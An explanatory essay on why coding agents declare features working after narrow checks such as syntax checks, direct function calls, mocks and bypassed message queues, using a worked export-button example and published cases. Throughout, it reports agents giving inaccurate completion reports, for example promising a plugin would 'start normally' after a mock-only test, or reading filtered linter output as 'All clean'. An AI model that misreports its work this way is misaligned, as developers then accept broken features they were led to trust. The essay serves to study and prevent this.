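# Why coding agents report features as working without testing what the user does

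## The path a user takes through a feature, and the ways to test it

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and reads the results in a loop until it decides that a programming task is complete. Developers use these agents to fix bugs and add features to existing software. An agent usually tests its work, then writes a closing message about what it did and whether the result works. Often, the agent has run only one piece of the feature in isolation but reports that the feature works for the user.

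One such report concerned a plugin for OpenCode, a coding agent that runs in the terminal. The plugin hung at startup. The agent working on it rebuilt the plugin and ran a standalone test of its initialization, which passed in 19 milliseconds. The test replaced OpenCode's real services with a mock client, which returns fixed answers. The agent then asked the user to retry and said that the plugin should "start normally", without hanging. The user tried at once, and the plugin hung again. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found this case in SWE-chat, a collection of logged conversations between developers and agents. They grant that "should" and the request to retry expressed some doubt, but the assurance still went beyond the test, which never used the services that the plugin needs to start.

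*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found inaccurate reporting in 22.58% of 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to a coding agent.

### How a coding agent works

A language model can only take in and produce text, so it needs the software around it, called the harness, to open files and start programs. The programmer Simon Willison explains in *How coding agents work* that the harness begins the conversation with instructions the user does not see, sometimes hundreds of lines long, which include a list of tools. To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format. The harness finds the request in the text, carries it out, and adds the result to the conversation. It then sends the whole conversation back to the model, because the model keeps no memory between calls. The most powerful tools run code, so an agent can start a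 test suite, a web server or a browser if they are available on its machine.

The harness also manages what Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* calls state and control flow, including when the agent may stop. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are both harnesses, and the same model can behave differently in different harnesses.

A coding agent works on a feature in a loop. It searches the project for the relevant code, edits a file, runs a command to check the edit, reads an error, and edits again. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that the loop repeats until the model stops requesting tools and writes a message to the user instead. That message hands control back to the user. A harness can impose further conditions, such as a passing test, but in the plain loop the model's message is enough to end the work.

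The agent's closing message, or completion report, is the model's short account of a much longer record. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, distinguishes the transcript (the complete record of outputs, tool calls and intermediate results) from the outcome (the state of the world when the agent has finished). An agent that books flights may end its transcript by saying it has booked one, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. In the OpenCode case, the agent promised a normal start in its completion report, the transcript contained a passing test against a mock, and the outcome was a plugin that hung.

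People increasingly hand a task to an agent and come back to a message or a proposed change instead of following each command. Most developers see the report first, and Yang and colleagues observe that it is often the only account they read before accepting the work. A second agent that picks up the task later may also have only the report.

### A button with six links behind it

The user path is the full chain of steps from a user's action to the result the user sees. An invented but ordinary feature makes it easier to follow. A web application has an account page, and a developer asks an agent to add a button labelled "Export my data", which should give users a file of everything the application stores about them. The path has six links:

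1. The button sends a request to the server.
2. The server accepts the request and checks that the user has logged in.
3. The server puts a job on a message queue.
4. A worker takes the job and calls the export function.
5. The export function builds the file.
6. The page shows a download link.

A message queue holds jobs from one part of a program until another part picks them up. Applications use queues for slow work, such as building an export file. That might take several minutes, which is too long to keep the browser waiting, so the server puts a short message ("export account 4127") on the queue and responds to the browser immediately. The worker is a separate program, often on a separate machine and with its own settings, that only processes these messages.

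The export function in link 5 is internal, so users reach it only through the other links. It may well contain most of the new code, but a user gets a file only if all six links work and each passes the right thing to the next. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent raised a service's default search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page and search again. The page still sent its own limit of 100 with each search, so the new default never took effect. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an internal merge routine that passed the agent's custom test while the live server address kept its old behaviour.

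Where the path begins depends on the software. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes instructions telling a model that checks an agent's work to run that work through "the actual command, route, CLI, or UI" that the user hits. A route is an address on a server, and a CLI is an interface of typed commands. For a command-line tool, the path starts in a terminal rather than a browser. For a library, which is code that programmers call from their own programs, calling a function is what the user does. A check that calls a function can therefore cover the entire path in one project but only one link out of six in another.

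### Seven kinds of check, from narrow to wide

The table lists common ways an agent can check the export feature it has just written. It orders them by reach, which is the number of links in the export path that each check runs.

| Check | What the agent does | Links that run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax check | Parses the text of the files | None |
| Type check | Compares the kinds of data that pieces of code pass and expect | None |
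| Build | Turns the source code into a program ready to start | None |
| Unit test | Runs one part, such as the export function, on prepared inputs | Usually 5 alone |
| Direct call | Runs the export function from a script or a terminal command | 5 |
| Request to the server | Sends the request that the button would send | 2 and 3; also 4 and 5 if a worker is running |
| End-to-end test in a browser | Clicks the button, waits for the link, opens the file | 1 to 6 |

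A syntax check tests whether a file follows the grammar of its programming language. The source code of one coding agent (*atomcode-core 4.23.1* on docs.rs) includes such a check, which looks through recently edited files for mismatched brackets, missing closings and duplicate declarations. A type check goes further and can flag mismatches between parts of the code without running them, such as the worker passing an account number to an export function that takes an e-mail address. A build translates and packages the code, and it fails if, for instance, a file refers to another file that does not exist. These checks can cover the code of all six links, but none of them performs an export.

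Agents that type-check their code do not always run it. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) logged type checks and runs of the finished demo program separately. OpenAI's GPT-5 called the type checker about four times per trial on average, but ran the demo in only 53% of trials. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 ran it in every trial. Newer models have since replaced both, but code that compiles can still fail when it runs.

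A unit test is an automated test of one function or component on its own. For the export function, it might supply a made-up account with three orders and compare the resulting file with the expected one. The test stays in the project, so developers can run it again after every change. In a direct call, the agent runs the same function from a throwaway script and checks the output. In Python this can be done with a single terminal command, and agents sometimes do it without prompting, according to Willison in *Agentic manual testing*. A direct call can use the real database, which makes it a better test of link 5 than a unit test with invented data. But it still starts at link 5, because the script calls the function in place of the worker, without using the button, the server or the queue.

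Sending a request to the server tests more of the path. The usual tool is curl, a program that sends web requests from the terminal. In the export example, the server replies as soon as it has put the job on the queue, so a successful reply is evidence only about links 2 and 3. To test links 4 and 5, the agent must have a worker running and then check that the file exists. Because the agent writes the request itself, this method doesn't test the request that the page creates.

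An end-to-end test starts where the user starts and checks the result the user would see. For web pages, this means driving a real browser from code. Willison considers Playwright, an open-source library from Microsoft, the most powerful tool for this at present, and reports that agents use such tools very well. Even in a real browser, a test that clicks the button, sees the words "Export started" and stops has covered only links 1 to 3 and whatever part of the page displays the words. A good standard, from the developer's post *Your Coding Agent Should Watch Its Own Work Run* (2026), is to check which control the agent used, what happened after the click, and whether the intended result was still there on a fresh read. The post gives the example of a button that looks right on the page but saves the wrong record.

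### Mocks and continuous integration

A mock is a stand-in for a real component that gives fixed answers during a test. A unit test of the server's part in the export might use a mock queue that accepts any job and returns "OK". A test of the export function might use a mock database that always returns the same three orders. Developers use mocks because a test should not send real e-mails, charge real credit cards, or fail when another company's service is down. But a mock behaves as its author expects the real component to behave. If the real queue rejects the job because of its format, a test with the mock queue still passes.

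Any check that runs code can use mocks. A browser test, for example, may intercept the page's request and supply an invented reply. The link numbers in the table apply only to tests that use the real components.

Continuous integration (CI) automatically runs a chosen set of checks on a server each time the code changes. The set typically includes a linter (a program that flags suspicious or untidy code), a type check and the project's automated tests. When all of them pass, the change gets a green mark, which reviewers rely on heavily. CI runs the checks regularly but doesn't extend what they cover. If none of a project's tests reach the queue, an export feature will get a green mark even if its worker never receives a job. In *828 Tests Passed. The Feature Didn't Work*, the developer Raph describes a platform for AI agents that had linting, type checks and tests running on every push, yet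 never delivered a user's task to the agent that was supposed to carry it out.

### Why developers write narrow tests

Narrow tests are still worth writing, and experienced developers write many of them, partly because they are fast. An agent can run a 19-millisecond test after every edit. Vercel, a web hosting company, advises in its course on building agents to run the type check first because it fails fastest and the build last because it is slowest. Anthropic's guide describes code-based checks of an agent's work as fast, cheap, objective, reproducible and easy to debug.

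Narrow tests also locate faults. If a browser test of the export fails because no download link appears, the fault could be in any of the six links in the path, or in the test itself. If a unit test also shows that the export function crashes on accounts with no orders, the developer knows where to look. Narrow tests also make unusual conditions easier to set up. Testing a customer name that contains a comma takes one line in a unit test, whereas a browser test needs an account with that name in a running copy of the application.

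Tests that cover more of the application are harder to run and maintain. In *grounded take on agentic coding*, the developer of iximiuz Labs estimates that an agent loses about 90% of its usefulness without a working development environment, because many of his project's tests span several components or the whole application. Checking a change often requires a browser too, and he can run only one copy of the development server at a time, which limits how many agents can usefully work in parallel. Browser tests also have a reputation for breaking whenever the page changes slightly. Willison thinks this is less of a problem now that agents can do the tedious upkeep.

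He uses both kinds of test. His agents write unit tests, then try the software out through a terminal command, a web request or a browser, and he likes to see a feature working himself before he releases it. To keep a fault found in these trials from coming back, the agent first writes a narrower, automated test that fails because of the fault, then repairs the code until the test passes.

Standing instructions to agents do not always require both. A sample in Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* has the agent run the build, the tests and the linter before it reports any task complete, and paste the output. Pasting the output is useful because it shows the developer part of the transcript. However, all three commands could succeed without anything pressing the export button, unless the project's test command includes a browser test.

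Whether a narrow check misleads anyone depends on how the agent reports it. Suppose an agent calls an export function directly and gets a correct file for a test account. If it reports that result and says it has not tried the button, the report is accurate and a developer can act on it. Reporting "Users can now export their data" after the same call would make the check a verification shortcut, which is a check that covers part of the user path but that the agent treats as evidence for all of it.

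## Syntax checks, direct function calls and bypassed queues

Any check that covers only part of the user path can become a verification shortcut, and the faults it misses depend on which part it leaves out. Suppose an agent has just written the "Export my data" feature in JavaScript, with six steps from the button to the download link, and now has to test it.

### Checks that never run the feature

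A syntax check catches little beyond missing brackets and unfinished lines. If the worker's code calls `buildExprot` instead of `buildExport`, the file still parses, because a misspelt name is valid syntax. The error appears only when a job arrives and the program tries to call the misspelt function.

*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a real fault of this type. An agent built on Devstral Small 2, a small open model, was repairing Django, a framework for building websites in Python. In the function that runs Django's commands, the agent used a name that the file never imported. Python can parse such a file, but it stops with an error when it reaches the name. The test runner called the same function while starting up, so neither of the two requested test suites ran, but the agent still claimed a fix.

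A type checker would usually catch both errors, but it often can't follow data from one step of a user path to the next, because many steps connect through plain text. For example, the page might send its request to `/api/export` while the server listens at `/api/exports`. Both are valid text, so the type check passes, but the user who clicks the button gets a "not found" error.

A program can also build and start when the button isn't connected to the new code. Even Go's compiler, which rejects unused imports and unused local variables, accepts a function that nothing calls.

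Upsquad's *Retrospective* (2026) lists six incidents of this kind across 20 pull requests (proposed sets of changes) in a Go project that uses Claude subagents for its backend work. The project calls it "shelfware" when a new component has an interface, an implementation and unit tests, but the program never uses it in production. In one incident, the whole system for approving agents' actions was missing from the running program. A text search for five of its functions found no production code that called them. The build, the tests and Go's standard check for suspicious code had all passed. Reviewers found all six incidents before release, and the rework took about four hours. Upsquad rejected an automatic search for uncalled code because such a tool struggles to tell forgotten components from code that is unused by design, such as stand-ins for tests.

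Some parts of a feature lie outside the source code. Rajiv (2026), in *all tests pass is a warning not a clearance*, points out that compiling and type checking do not show whether an existing database has received its migration (the script that changes its structure) or whether the deployed program has the settings it needs.

### Direct calls and the arguments the tester chose

If a direct call for account 4127 returns a correct file, that is evidence that link 5 works for that account with the database and settings the call used. If the hard part of the job was formatting addresses or adding up refunds, this may be the most useful check the agent can make.

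However, the agent now supplies every value the earlier links would have. In the finished application, the server takes the account number from the user's login session. Suppose several users can share one account, and the server mistakenly puts the user's number on the queue instead of the account number. User 912 then receives the data of account 912, which belongs to someone else. The agent's call for account 4127 involves no login, so it always returns the right file.

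One of Upsquad's incidents was similar. A component was supposed to resume a paused session once someone approved it. Its unit tests built the component themselves and passed, but the production startup code built it with an empty value in place of the pause manager, so approved sessions would have stayed paused.

Direct calls also skip routing. In another Upsquad incident, the agents had written two handlers, which are functions that respond to requests at particular server addresses, but had not attached either one to an address. A test could still call the handlers directly, but a person clicking an approval link in an e-mail would not have reached them.

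A script started from the agent's terminal also inherits that terminal's settings, such as the database address and the folder for finished files, but the worker may run on another machine. If the export function saves its file to a local folder, the agent will find it there. In production, the file will be on the worker's disk, and the web server will look for it on its own. Test accounts also tend to be small, and an export that quickly handles three orders may exceed the worker's memory or time limit with 200,000.

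A direct call can also mislead an agent that reads the result from the wrong place. Rajiv reviewed an agent's change that was supposed to make each of three services measure how long an outside request took, return that time and save it. All 1,297 tests passed, but the third service had no database column for the time and no migration to add one. The tests created fresh databases from the program's own definitions, and none of them sent the new value through a real save.

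Rajiv explains how such a fault can stay hidden in SQLAlchemy, a Python library for working with databases. If a program assigns a value to a field that has no column, SQLAlchemy raises no error. The value stays on the object in memory, so a test that reads the same object finds it, but a fresh read from the database would not. In a small exercise built around this fault, Rajiv also tried a version that sent the row to the database but never committed it, so the change never became permanent. The check on the original object passed again, but a fresh read found no row.

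### What a queue does to a job

Calling the export function directly also bypasses the queue and all the steps involved in using it. Normally, the server turns the job into a message (serialization) and labels it with the name of the task. A worker receives the message, turns it back into data, finds the function registered under that name and runs it with the worker's own permissions. If the function fails, the queue may deliver the job again.

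Serialization alone can break a feature that has passed a direct call. Suppose users can choose a start date for their export. JavaScript represents a date as a `Date` object, which comes with methods (functions attached to the object) such as `getTime()`, which returns the date as a number. The export function uses that method to select orders:

```js
const job = { accountId: 4127, since: new Date("2026-01-01") };

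// Direct call: job.since is a Date, so job.since.getTime() works
buildExport(job);

// Through the queue: the job becomes text and then data again
const message = JSON.stringify(job);
// {"accountId":4127,"since":"2026-01-01T00:00:00.000Z"}
buildExport(JSON.parse(message));
// TypeError: job.since.getTime is not a function
```

Many queues use JSON for their messages, a text format that has no type for dates. `JSON.stringify` writes the date as text, and `JSON.parse` leaves it as text because nothing in the message marks it as a date. When the worker calls `getTime()`, it stops with an error because text has no such method. By then the server has already replied, and the user sees a page that says the export has started.

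A type check would probably miss this. In TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checking, the agent can declare that `since` is a `Date`. But `JSON.parse` returns a value of type `any`, which the checker accepts wherever the code expects a `Date`. The type check could pass and the agent's direct call could produce a correct file, while every job that arrives through the queue fails.

A small change to the function makes the fault harder to notice. Suppose it compares dates with `order.createdAt >= job.since`, without calling a method. With a `Date` on the left and a date stored as text on the right, JavaScript tries to convert both to numbers. The text becomes `NaN` ("not a number"), so the comparison is false for every order. The worker reports success, and the user downloads an export with no orders.

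The fix is to convert the text back into a date when the job arrives. The documentation for Celery, a Python task queue, has a similar conversion in a sample task that places an order. The task first turns the price back into a decimal number, with a comment that JSON makes it text. Its unit test calls the task directly with a decimal number, so the test would still pass if someone deleted the conversion, although every order arriving through the queue would then have text for a price.

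Task names cause other failures. A message contains the name of a task, and a worker can run the task only if it has registered a function under that name. In *Celery not registering background callbacks in task list*, a thread on the Plotly forum, a developer had started the workers from the wrong file, so they did not register the application's background jobs. Starting them from the right file fixed the problem. A direct call imports the function itself, so it works even if no worker has registered it.

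A single successful call also doesn't test what happens when a queue worker dies. By default, a Celery worker acknowledges a message just before it runs the job, and according to Celery's guide, a job that has started will never run again. If the machine loses power halfway through an export, the user gets no file. Developers can instead have the worker acknowledge the message after the job finishes. Another worker may then pick up an interrupted job and run it from the beginning, which gets the user the file but might also send two e-mails announcing it.

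It is also easy to write a retry test that never runs a retry. Celery's sample test for failures replaces the retry function with a mock. A pass shows that the task requests a retry after a database error, but not whether the job runs again or what the second attempt does with a half-written file.

A queue's own settings can cause it to discard jobs. *Basedash's what we learned running background jobs on postgres* describes a feature that was supposed to write a daily digest for each customer organisation. A policy setting in the company's queue software dropped 92% of the jobs, and only one organisation per hour got its digest. Basedash noticed when one customer had received nothing for weeks. The jobs had produced no errors because they had never entered the queue. Calling the digest function directly would have bypassed the setting.

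Calling the function directly can miss permission errors, because the agent's script usually runs with the developer's access rights, while the worker runs with its own. If the worker can read the database but can't write to the file store, the direct call succeeds but the real job fails.

Test tools offer some compromises between a direct call and a real worker. Celery's "eager mode" runs a job immediately inside the program that submitted it. According to Celery's documentation, this only emulates a worker and differs from a real one in many ways. Celery also provides a test worker that runs in a separate thread of the test program. The job then goes through a live worker, but the test can choose that worker's settings, so it may miss a fault in the production worker's settings.

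### A background worker that kept failing

*The Feature That Has Never Worked* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes in unusual detail a background worker that failed seven times in thirteen days. The worker is part of Zabriskie, a social app for live music fans that Meiklejohn develops mostly with Claude Code. The worker has no message queue. Every 60 seconds, it checks for concerts whose start time has passed and changes their status from "scheduled" to "live", which opens the chat and notifies people who said they would attend.

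On the day it launched, the worker skipped every concert. The production system ran on Alpine Linux, a small version of Linux that does not include time-zone files by default, so every minute the worker failed to calculate each concert's local time and recorded no error. The same code would have calculated the times correctly on a laptop with time-zone files.

A fault five days later resembled the `Date` example. An earlier change had made the database return times as text, and a later change made the program expect time values. The worker kept running but got no usable results, and two days of concerts passed before anyone noticed. The worker also turned out to skip any concert without coordinates or a start time. Of 684 scheduled concerts, 204 had no coordinates and 176 had no start time. A tester who made up a concert for a direct call would probably have filled in every field and missed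 this problem.

The worker had no automated test when the text fault appeared, so nobody had mistaken a passing test for proof that it worked. Calling the whole function directly against a real database would probably have exposed the fault, but passing it a prepared list of concerts would not have.

### Mocks that repeat the code's mistake

A mock queue is especially risky when the same agent wrote both the mock and the code under test, because both can contain the same wrong assumption. Suppose the queue's `add` function expects the job's name first and its data second, but the agent reverses them in both the code and the mock. The test still passes. A mock that hands the job straight to the export function also never converts the `Date` to text, as the real queue would.

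Agents use mocks more than other contributors do. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined over 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025 in projects that had adopted coding agents. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. The count includes every kind of stand-in, and many of them were surely sensible, so we can't tell from the difference how many tests were misleading. Hora and Robbes also warn that mocks can stop matching the real code as it changes.

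Mistakes can enter the expected results of a test too. *On the risk of coding before testing (2026)* calls it "error propagation" when a language model writes faulty code and then writes tests that treat the fault as correct. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code (2026)*, models that saw faulty code wrote substantially more tests that passed on the faulty code and failed on the corrected version. Only 2.98% of the tests they wrote from faulty code exposed the fault by failing on the faulty code and passing on the corrected version. An agent that runs a test that treats the fault as correct gets no warning, because the test passes.

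A mock can also record the expected event when the wrong code triggered it. Programs often hold output in memory briefly, and "flushing" sends it on immediately. Gao studied repairs to a fault in Django, where calling `flush()` on an output wrapper had no effect on the underlying output. An agent using Qwen3-Coder-30B, another small open model, added a flush to every write but did not fix `flush()` itself. Django's official test writes some text, calls `flush()`, writes again and then checks whether a mock recorded a flush. The test passed because the writes had triggered one.

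Gao then cleared the mock's record after a write and called `flush()` alone, and the mock recorded nothing. The patch also introduced a crash on outputs that can write but have no flush function, which Django had previously supported. Devstral's repair made `flush()` work and passed the same official test, so that test could not distinguish the two repairs. This was a single fault in one project, and neither model was among the strongest available, so the case does not show how often agents make such repairs. The project's own developers wrote the official test, so poor test-writing by an agent cannot explain why the faulty patch passed.

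Agents can write good unit tests. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests (2026)* used mutation testing, which plants small faults in a program and counts how many the tests catch. Claude's tests caught 75% of the faults, Cursor's 65% and Codex's 55%, compared with 57% for tests written by people. Vacuous tests, which pass whatever the code does, were about as common among the agents' tests as among the human ones. Each agent test caught fewer faults on average, with 0.24 for Claude's tests and 3.43 for the human ones. But even if tests of the export function caught every planted fault, they would not show that the button sends a request.

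### Tests that use a browser but not the feature

Some tests open a real browser but skip the user's action. For example, a test for the download link on the account page might call a helper function, `createExport()`, that sends a request straight to the server. When the file is ready, the test opens the page in the browser and checks that the link appears. If the helper uses a real queue and worker, the test covers most of links 2 to 6. But it never clicks the button, so it would pass even if the button did nothing.

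*Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes how Claude tested Zabriskie, an app in which users search for an album, write about it and submit a post. Claude had written 154 end-to-end tests, including 33 for groups that follow a band's tour and 25 for a game in which songs compete, but none of them submitted a post through the form. The 11 tests in the file for posts checked that various pages appeared. Other tests needed posts to like or bookmark, and they created them with `createPost()`, a helper that sent posts directly to the server.

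When a test using that helper passes, it shows that the server accepts a well-formed post. The tests would not catch an inactive button on the form, or a form that sends the album's title where the server expects its number. Code coverage, the share of code that the tests run, might not reveal this gap. Meiklejohn had Claude measure it and found 263 server functions that the tests never ran. But the server's code for creating posts would count as covered, because `createPost()` runs it.

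The gap mattered when Claude had to add login checks to more than 25 server routes it had originally left open. The change affected every page of the app and broke several features. The 154 existing tests caught some of the damage, which is why Meiklejohn considers them useful, but none of them covered posting, the app's main function.

A server's reply can also suggest that a feature works when it doesn't. On SAM, the platform with 828 passing tests, one endpoint recorded a new agent session in memory but did not start the agent, so a test that checked only for a recorded session would have passed.

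*The Structural Engineer's Other Job* (Meiklejohn, 2026), published about a month after the post on missing tests, describes bugs that such tests had missed. A "Quick Post" button did nothing when a user tapped it, because it lacked the setting that makes a button submit a form. The test had checked only that the form appeared. A button for watching a livestream worked during the day but disappeared every evening because of a time-zone error, and its test had never run in the evening.

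Tapping the app's attendance button was supposed to save that the user would attend a concert and then publish a post for the user's friends. The first step worked, and the user saw a confirmation. But for concerts without a certain identifier, the server sent an empty string to a database column that required a valid identifier. The database rejected it, the program suppressed the error, and no post appeared. Even a test that tapped the button and checked for the confirmation would have passed. To find the fault, a test had to open the feed and check for the post.

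### Ten Linux utilities written by agents

These gaps can survive a careful process with thousands of checks. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had agents write new versions of ten standard Linux command-line programs, using Claude Code with Opus 4.8. The agents were given the programs' manuals as the specification and were not allowed to run the existing programs or read their source code. One stage turned each manual into a checklist and a set of tests, and later stages designed, wrote and audited the program. The auditing agents were separate from those that wrote the code and started with a clean context.

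In a command-line program, what the user does can be as simple as typing an option and seeing its effect. The agents' version of `less`, which displays text one screen at a time, accepted and stored eleven options but never used them. Several documented options needed a scrolling mechanism that the agents had included in the design but never built. The faults remained after four rounds of audits and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. Shafique and colleagues found that some of the agents' tests checked only whether the program accepted an option, not whether the option changed the program's behavior.

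The gap was larger for the agents' version of `make`, a tool that builds programs from source code by following instructions in a file. It passed every test the agents had written and went through more than 20 rounds of audits, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers found this out when they tried it on real software, including the Linux kernel and 17 other packages such as PostgreSQL and SQLite. Adding the missing features and debugging them took about another week.

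Tests written by people did not always help. In `grep`, which searches text, the agents left out an option described in the manual. Four audits, the agents' tests and the original project's test suite all failed to catch the omission.

Once finished, however, the agents' programs were typically as reliable as the human-written versions under fuzz testing, and often more reliable. Fuzz testing feeds a program large amounts of random or altered input to try to make it crash or hang. Shafique and colleagues found 24 distinct failures, 19 in the human-written versions and 5 in the agents' versions. Three of those five came from libraries that the human-written versions also used.

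By then the researchers had repaired the programs, spending an extra week on `make`. Fuzz testing also counts only crashes and hangs as failures. `less` does neither when it ignores an option the user types, so a fuzz test would not have caught any of the eleven unused options.

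## The step from a passed check to "the feature works"

Going from a direct call that returned a correct file to the report "Users can now export their data" takes an argument, which agents rarely write out. It would go roughly like this:

1. The export function returned the right result.
2. The export function is what the feature consists of.
3. The links around the function work.
4. So the feature works for the user.

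The direct call supports only the first line. Taken literally, the second line is false, because a user needs all six links to get a file. Read more charitably, it means that the function contains all the code likely to go wrong, which is true only if the third line is safe to assume, and the call did not test the third line.

### What a pass shows about the function

Gao describes a piece of test evidence by five details: the version of the code, the check, the phase of the run (such as startup or the test itself), the operation, and the recorded sign of success. For the export call, these would be the current code, a script, the script's main step, an export for account 4127, and a file on disk. This evidence doesn't support a claim about another version or another operation.

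It is easy to overlook which version of the code was tested. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final repair program produced the required output in both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. The last edit may have been harmless, but the model had not tested it.

A check's result can also depend on what the program did beforehand. Gao tested a fault in zstd, a compression library. Decoding an empty piece of data was supposed to request no extra memory, but the faulty code requested four bytes on first use. It passed the check if the library had already been used.

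An agent can also misread the result. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that ran Biome, which checks the formatting of web code, and filtered the output down to one line. The line listed 236 files checked and no fixes applied, and the agent reported "All clean." But Biome can print that line even when it has found errors, and a later run did find one.

### Why tested parts do not make a tested feature

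Testing theorists rejected the second line of the argument long before coding agents existed. In *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, Weyuker (1986) set out rules that any standard for adequate testing should satisfy. Under one of them, the anticomposition axiom, a set of tests can be adequate for program P, and the outputs P produces can be adequate tests for program Q, yet the same set can be inadequate for P followed by Q. Weyuker argues that combining programs adds complexity and interactions. Without this axiom, developers could test the lowest-level modules and stop, which she calls "clearly not reasonable".

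The axiom establishes only that such programs exist, so we can't use it to determine whether the export feature is one of them. Rosenblum (1997) makes this criticism in *Adequate Testing of Component-Based Software* and offers a more practical definition. He divides a component's possible inputs into those the larger program sends and those it never sends. The component's tests are adequate for that program only if they cover each relevant category of input the program sends. A direct call with a `Date` object fails this standard if the queue always delivers dates as text, because the program never sends that input.

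Rosenblum's definition can also justify testing less. If the export function can write four file formats but the page requests only one, the agent can leave the other three untested and still have good evidence about whether the button works.

Weyuker's second axiom gives a reason not to rely on the end-to-end test alone. Her example is a program with a sorting routine that only receives data already in order. Tests of the whole program may be adequate even though the routine has hardly had to sort anything. Similarly, a browser test on an account with three orders, already sorted by date, gives little evidence of how the export function would sort a disordered list, so calling the function directly is still useful.

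### The defence that everything else already worked

The direct call is no evidence for the third line, because the agent's script replaces the earlier links. In its instructions for a checking model, *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* warns that importing a program's internals and calling them "proves YOUR call, not the deliverable".

An agent could still defend the third line with older evidence. The page, server, queue and worker all ran before the change, and the change was small. This argument is reasonable, and developers rely on it every day.

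*Towards Understanding Software Evolution*, by Purushothaman and Perry, gives it some support. They studied the change history of a nearly two-million-line part of the software for Lucent's 5ESS telephone exchanges. Fewer than 4% of one-line changes introduced an error, although a well-known figure in the industry had claimed that half of all such changes were wrong. Roughly 40% of bug fixes introduced more bugs. The study counted a change as faulty if a later bug fix altered the same lines, so it would have missed a change that broke code elsewhere if developers repaired the damage there. People wrote this software, and agents may have different error rates.

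Agents can break working code with a small edit. Gao describes a repair to pytest, a testing tool for Python, in which models from two families made the same mistake. The original code accepted a warning if it belonged to the requested category or any of its subcategories, and the new code accepted only an exact match. Both checks visible to the agents passed, and the agents declared the problem fixed. But a program that requested any warning could no longer retrieve one of a more specific type. The project's broader tests caught the fault.

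*SWE-Hub* (2026), a system that produces programming tasks for agents, deliberately introduces similar faults. It calls them "single-change ripple regressions", in which a local edit breaks distant code that relied on a particular order, limit or default value.

Benchmarks show that such damage is common among failed attempts. In *TensorBench* (2026), where agents extend a framework for numerical computing, from 44.1% (Codex 5.3) to 65.4% (Gemini 3.1) of failed attempts broke an existing test. In some of those attempts, every test the agent had added passed. *RepoClean* (2026) tested seven models on removing obsolete code, and all seven broke tests that had passed before. Neither result measures how often an ordinary small change does damage, because the first covers only failed attempts and the second only deletions, which are unusually risky.

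The defence is also weak because surrounding code that worked for the old feature may not be enough for the new one. In the search-limit case, the page kept sending its own limit, as it had before the change.

Feng and colleagues found that in 75.3% of unsuccessful runs, the agent had either left out a relevant check of the user path or tested a helper or stand-in instead. This does not show that these gaps caused the failures, since agents may skip the same checks when they succeed. But on the hardest tasks, inconsistent state shared between components accounted for 32.4% of failures, compared with 2.6% on tasks that some models solved. These failures fit the pattern because a helper function can work correctly while the shared state is still inconsistent.

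Passing the project's existing tests gives an agent more reason to claim success, but mainly shows that old behaviour still works. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 300 failed requests. In 184 of them, the agent claimed success after its last test run passed, and in 93 of those, that run used the project's own test suite.

If the agent has just written all six links of the export feature, "it already worked" is no defence at all.

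### Six links at 95%

Some invented numbers show how much a direct call can add. Suppose each of the six links has a 95% chance of working, and the faults are independent, so a fault in one link doesn't make a fault in another more or less likely. The feature fails if any link fails. Engineers call this a series model, and NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, part of a handbook from the US standards institute, notes that it assumes independence. The chance that the whole feature works is:

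0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁶ ≈ 73.5%

Now suppose the agent's direct call proves beyond doubt that link 5, the export function, works. Its 95% becomes 100%, and five uncertain links remain:

1 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 77.4%

The call has raised the chance that the user gets a file by less than four percentage points. The agent may have tested most of the new code, but the chance that the user gets no file is still more than one in five.

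The call helps more if the function was the difficult part. If link 5 had only a 60% chance of working, the feature would start with a 46.4% chance of working, and proving that link 5 works would raise that by 31 points, to 77.4%. The other five links could still fail, so the check can be worth running without justifying a report that the feature works.

The result is very different when the other links are old and well tested. Suppose a developer asks the agent to correct a column heading in the exported file. The agent edits only the export function, which still takes the same inputs and returns the same kind of file. A browser test of the whole export passed that morning, so we might give each of the other five links a 99.9% chance of working. The feature then has a 94.5% chance of working before the direct call and a 99.5% chance after it.

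In that situation, an agent can soundly infer "the feature works" from "the function works" by ordinary engineering standards if the application calls this function, the agent's call uses realistic inputs and the same settings as the application, and the older test covered the links that the new report depends on. Many small repairs meet these conditions, and a second browser test would add little.

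### When faults are not independent

Real faults often have common causes, so the links may not fail independently. Without assuming independence, if each of the six links has a 95% chance of working, the feature's chance of working could be anywhere from 70% to 95%. It is 70% if no two links ever fail together, because the six 5% risks then add up to 30%, and 95% if all six always fail together. After proof that link 5 works, the range becomes 73.7% to 100%.

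At the top of that range, one cause breaks either every link or none, so a single successful call rules that cause out. A database shared by every link might come close to this case. If it is down, the direct call fails too, provided the agent's script connects to the same database.

A misunderstanding shared by the code and its test is more troublesome, as when a mock repeats the code's mistake. If the agent thought the export should contain only orders, its page, function and test might all leave out the user's messages, and a passing test would not make the feature any more likely to work. *RepoClean* gives a real example from explainshell, a program that explains terminal commands. The model Kimi deleted an interface that the program still needed, then wrote a test to confirm that it was gone. The new test passed, but an existing test file that used to pass failed.

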